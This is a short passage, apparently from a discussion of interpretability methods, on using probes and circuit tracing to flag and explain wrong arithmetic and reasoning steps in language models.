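Sometimes one method is enough. Sun and colleagues used a probe to flag addition steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. Asking the model to redo each flagged step corrected up to 11.8% of the wrong ones, and most wordings of the request made none of the right ones wrong. This didn't require a circuit, though explaining why the rest stayed wrong might. Someone who already has a single strange answer to explain can trace its circuit without using a probe first.

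Probes and circuits are hardest to combine on long reasoning. A probe can flag a solution of several thousand tokens as probably wrong, but circuit tracing has to start from a single token, and the probes that Subhnil and Belkhiter tested were no better than a rule based on length at finding the faulty step. A person, or a program that checks each step, still has to find the error before a circuit can help explain it.
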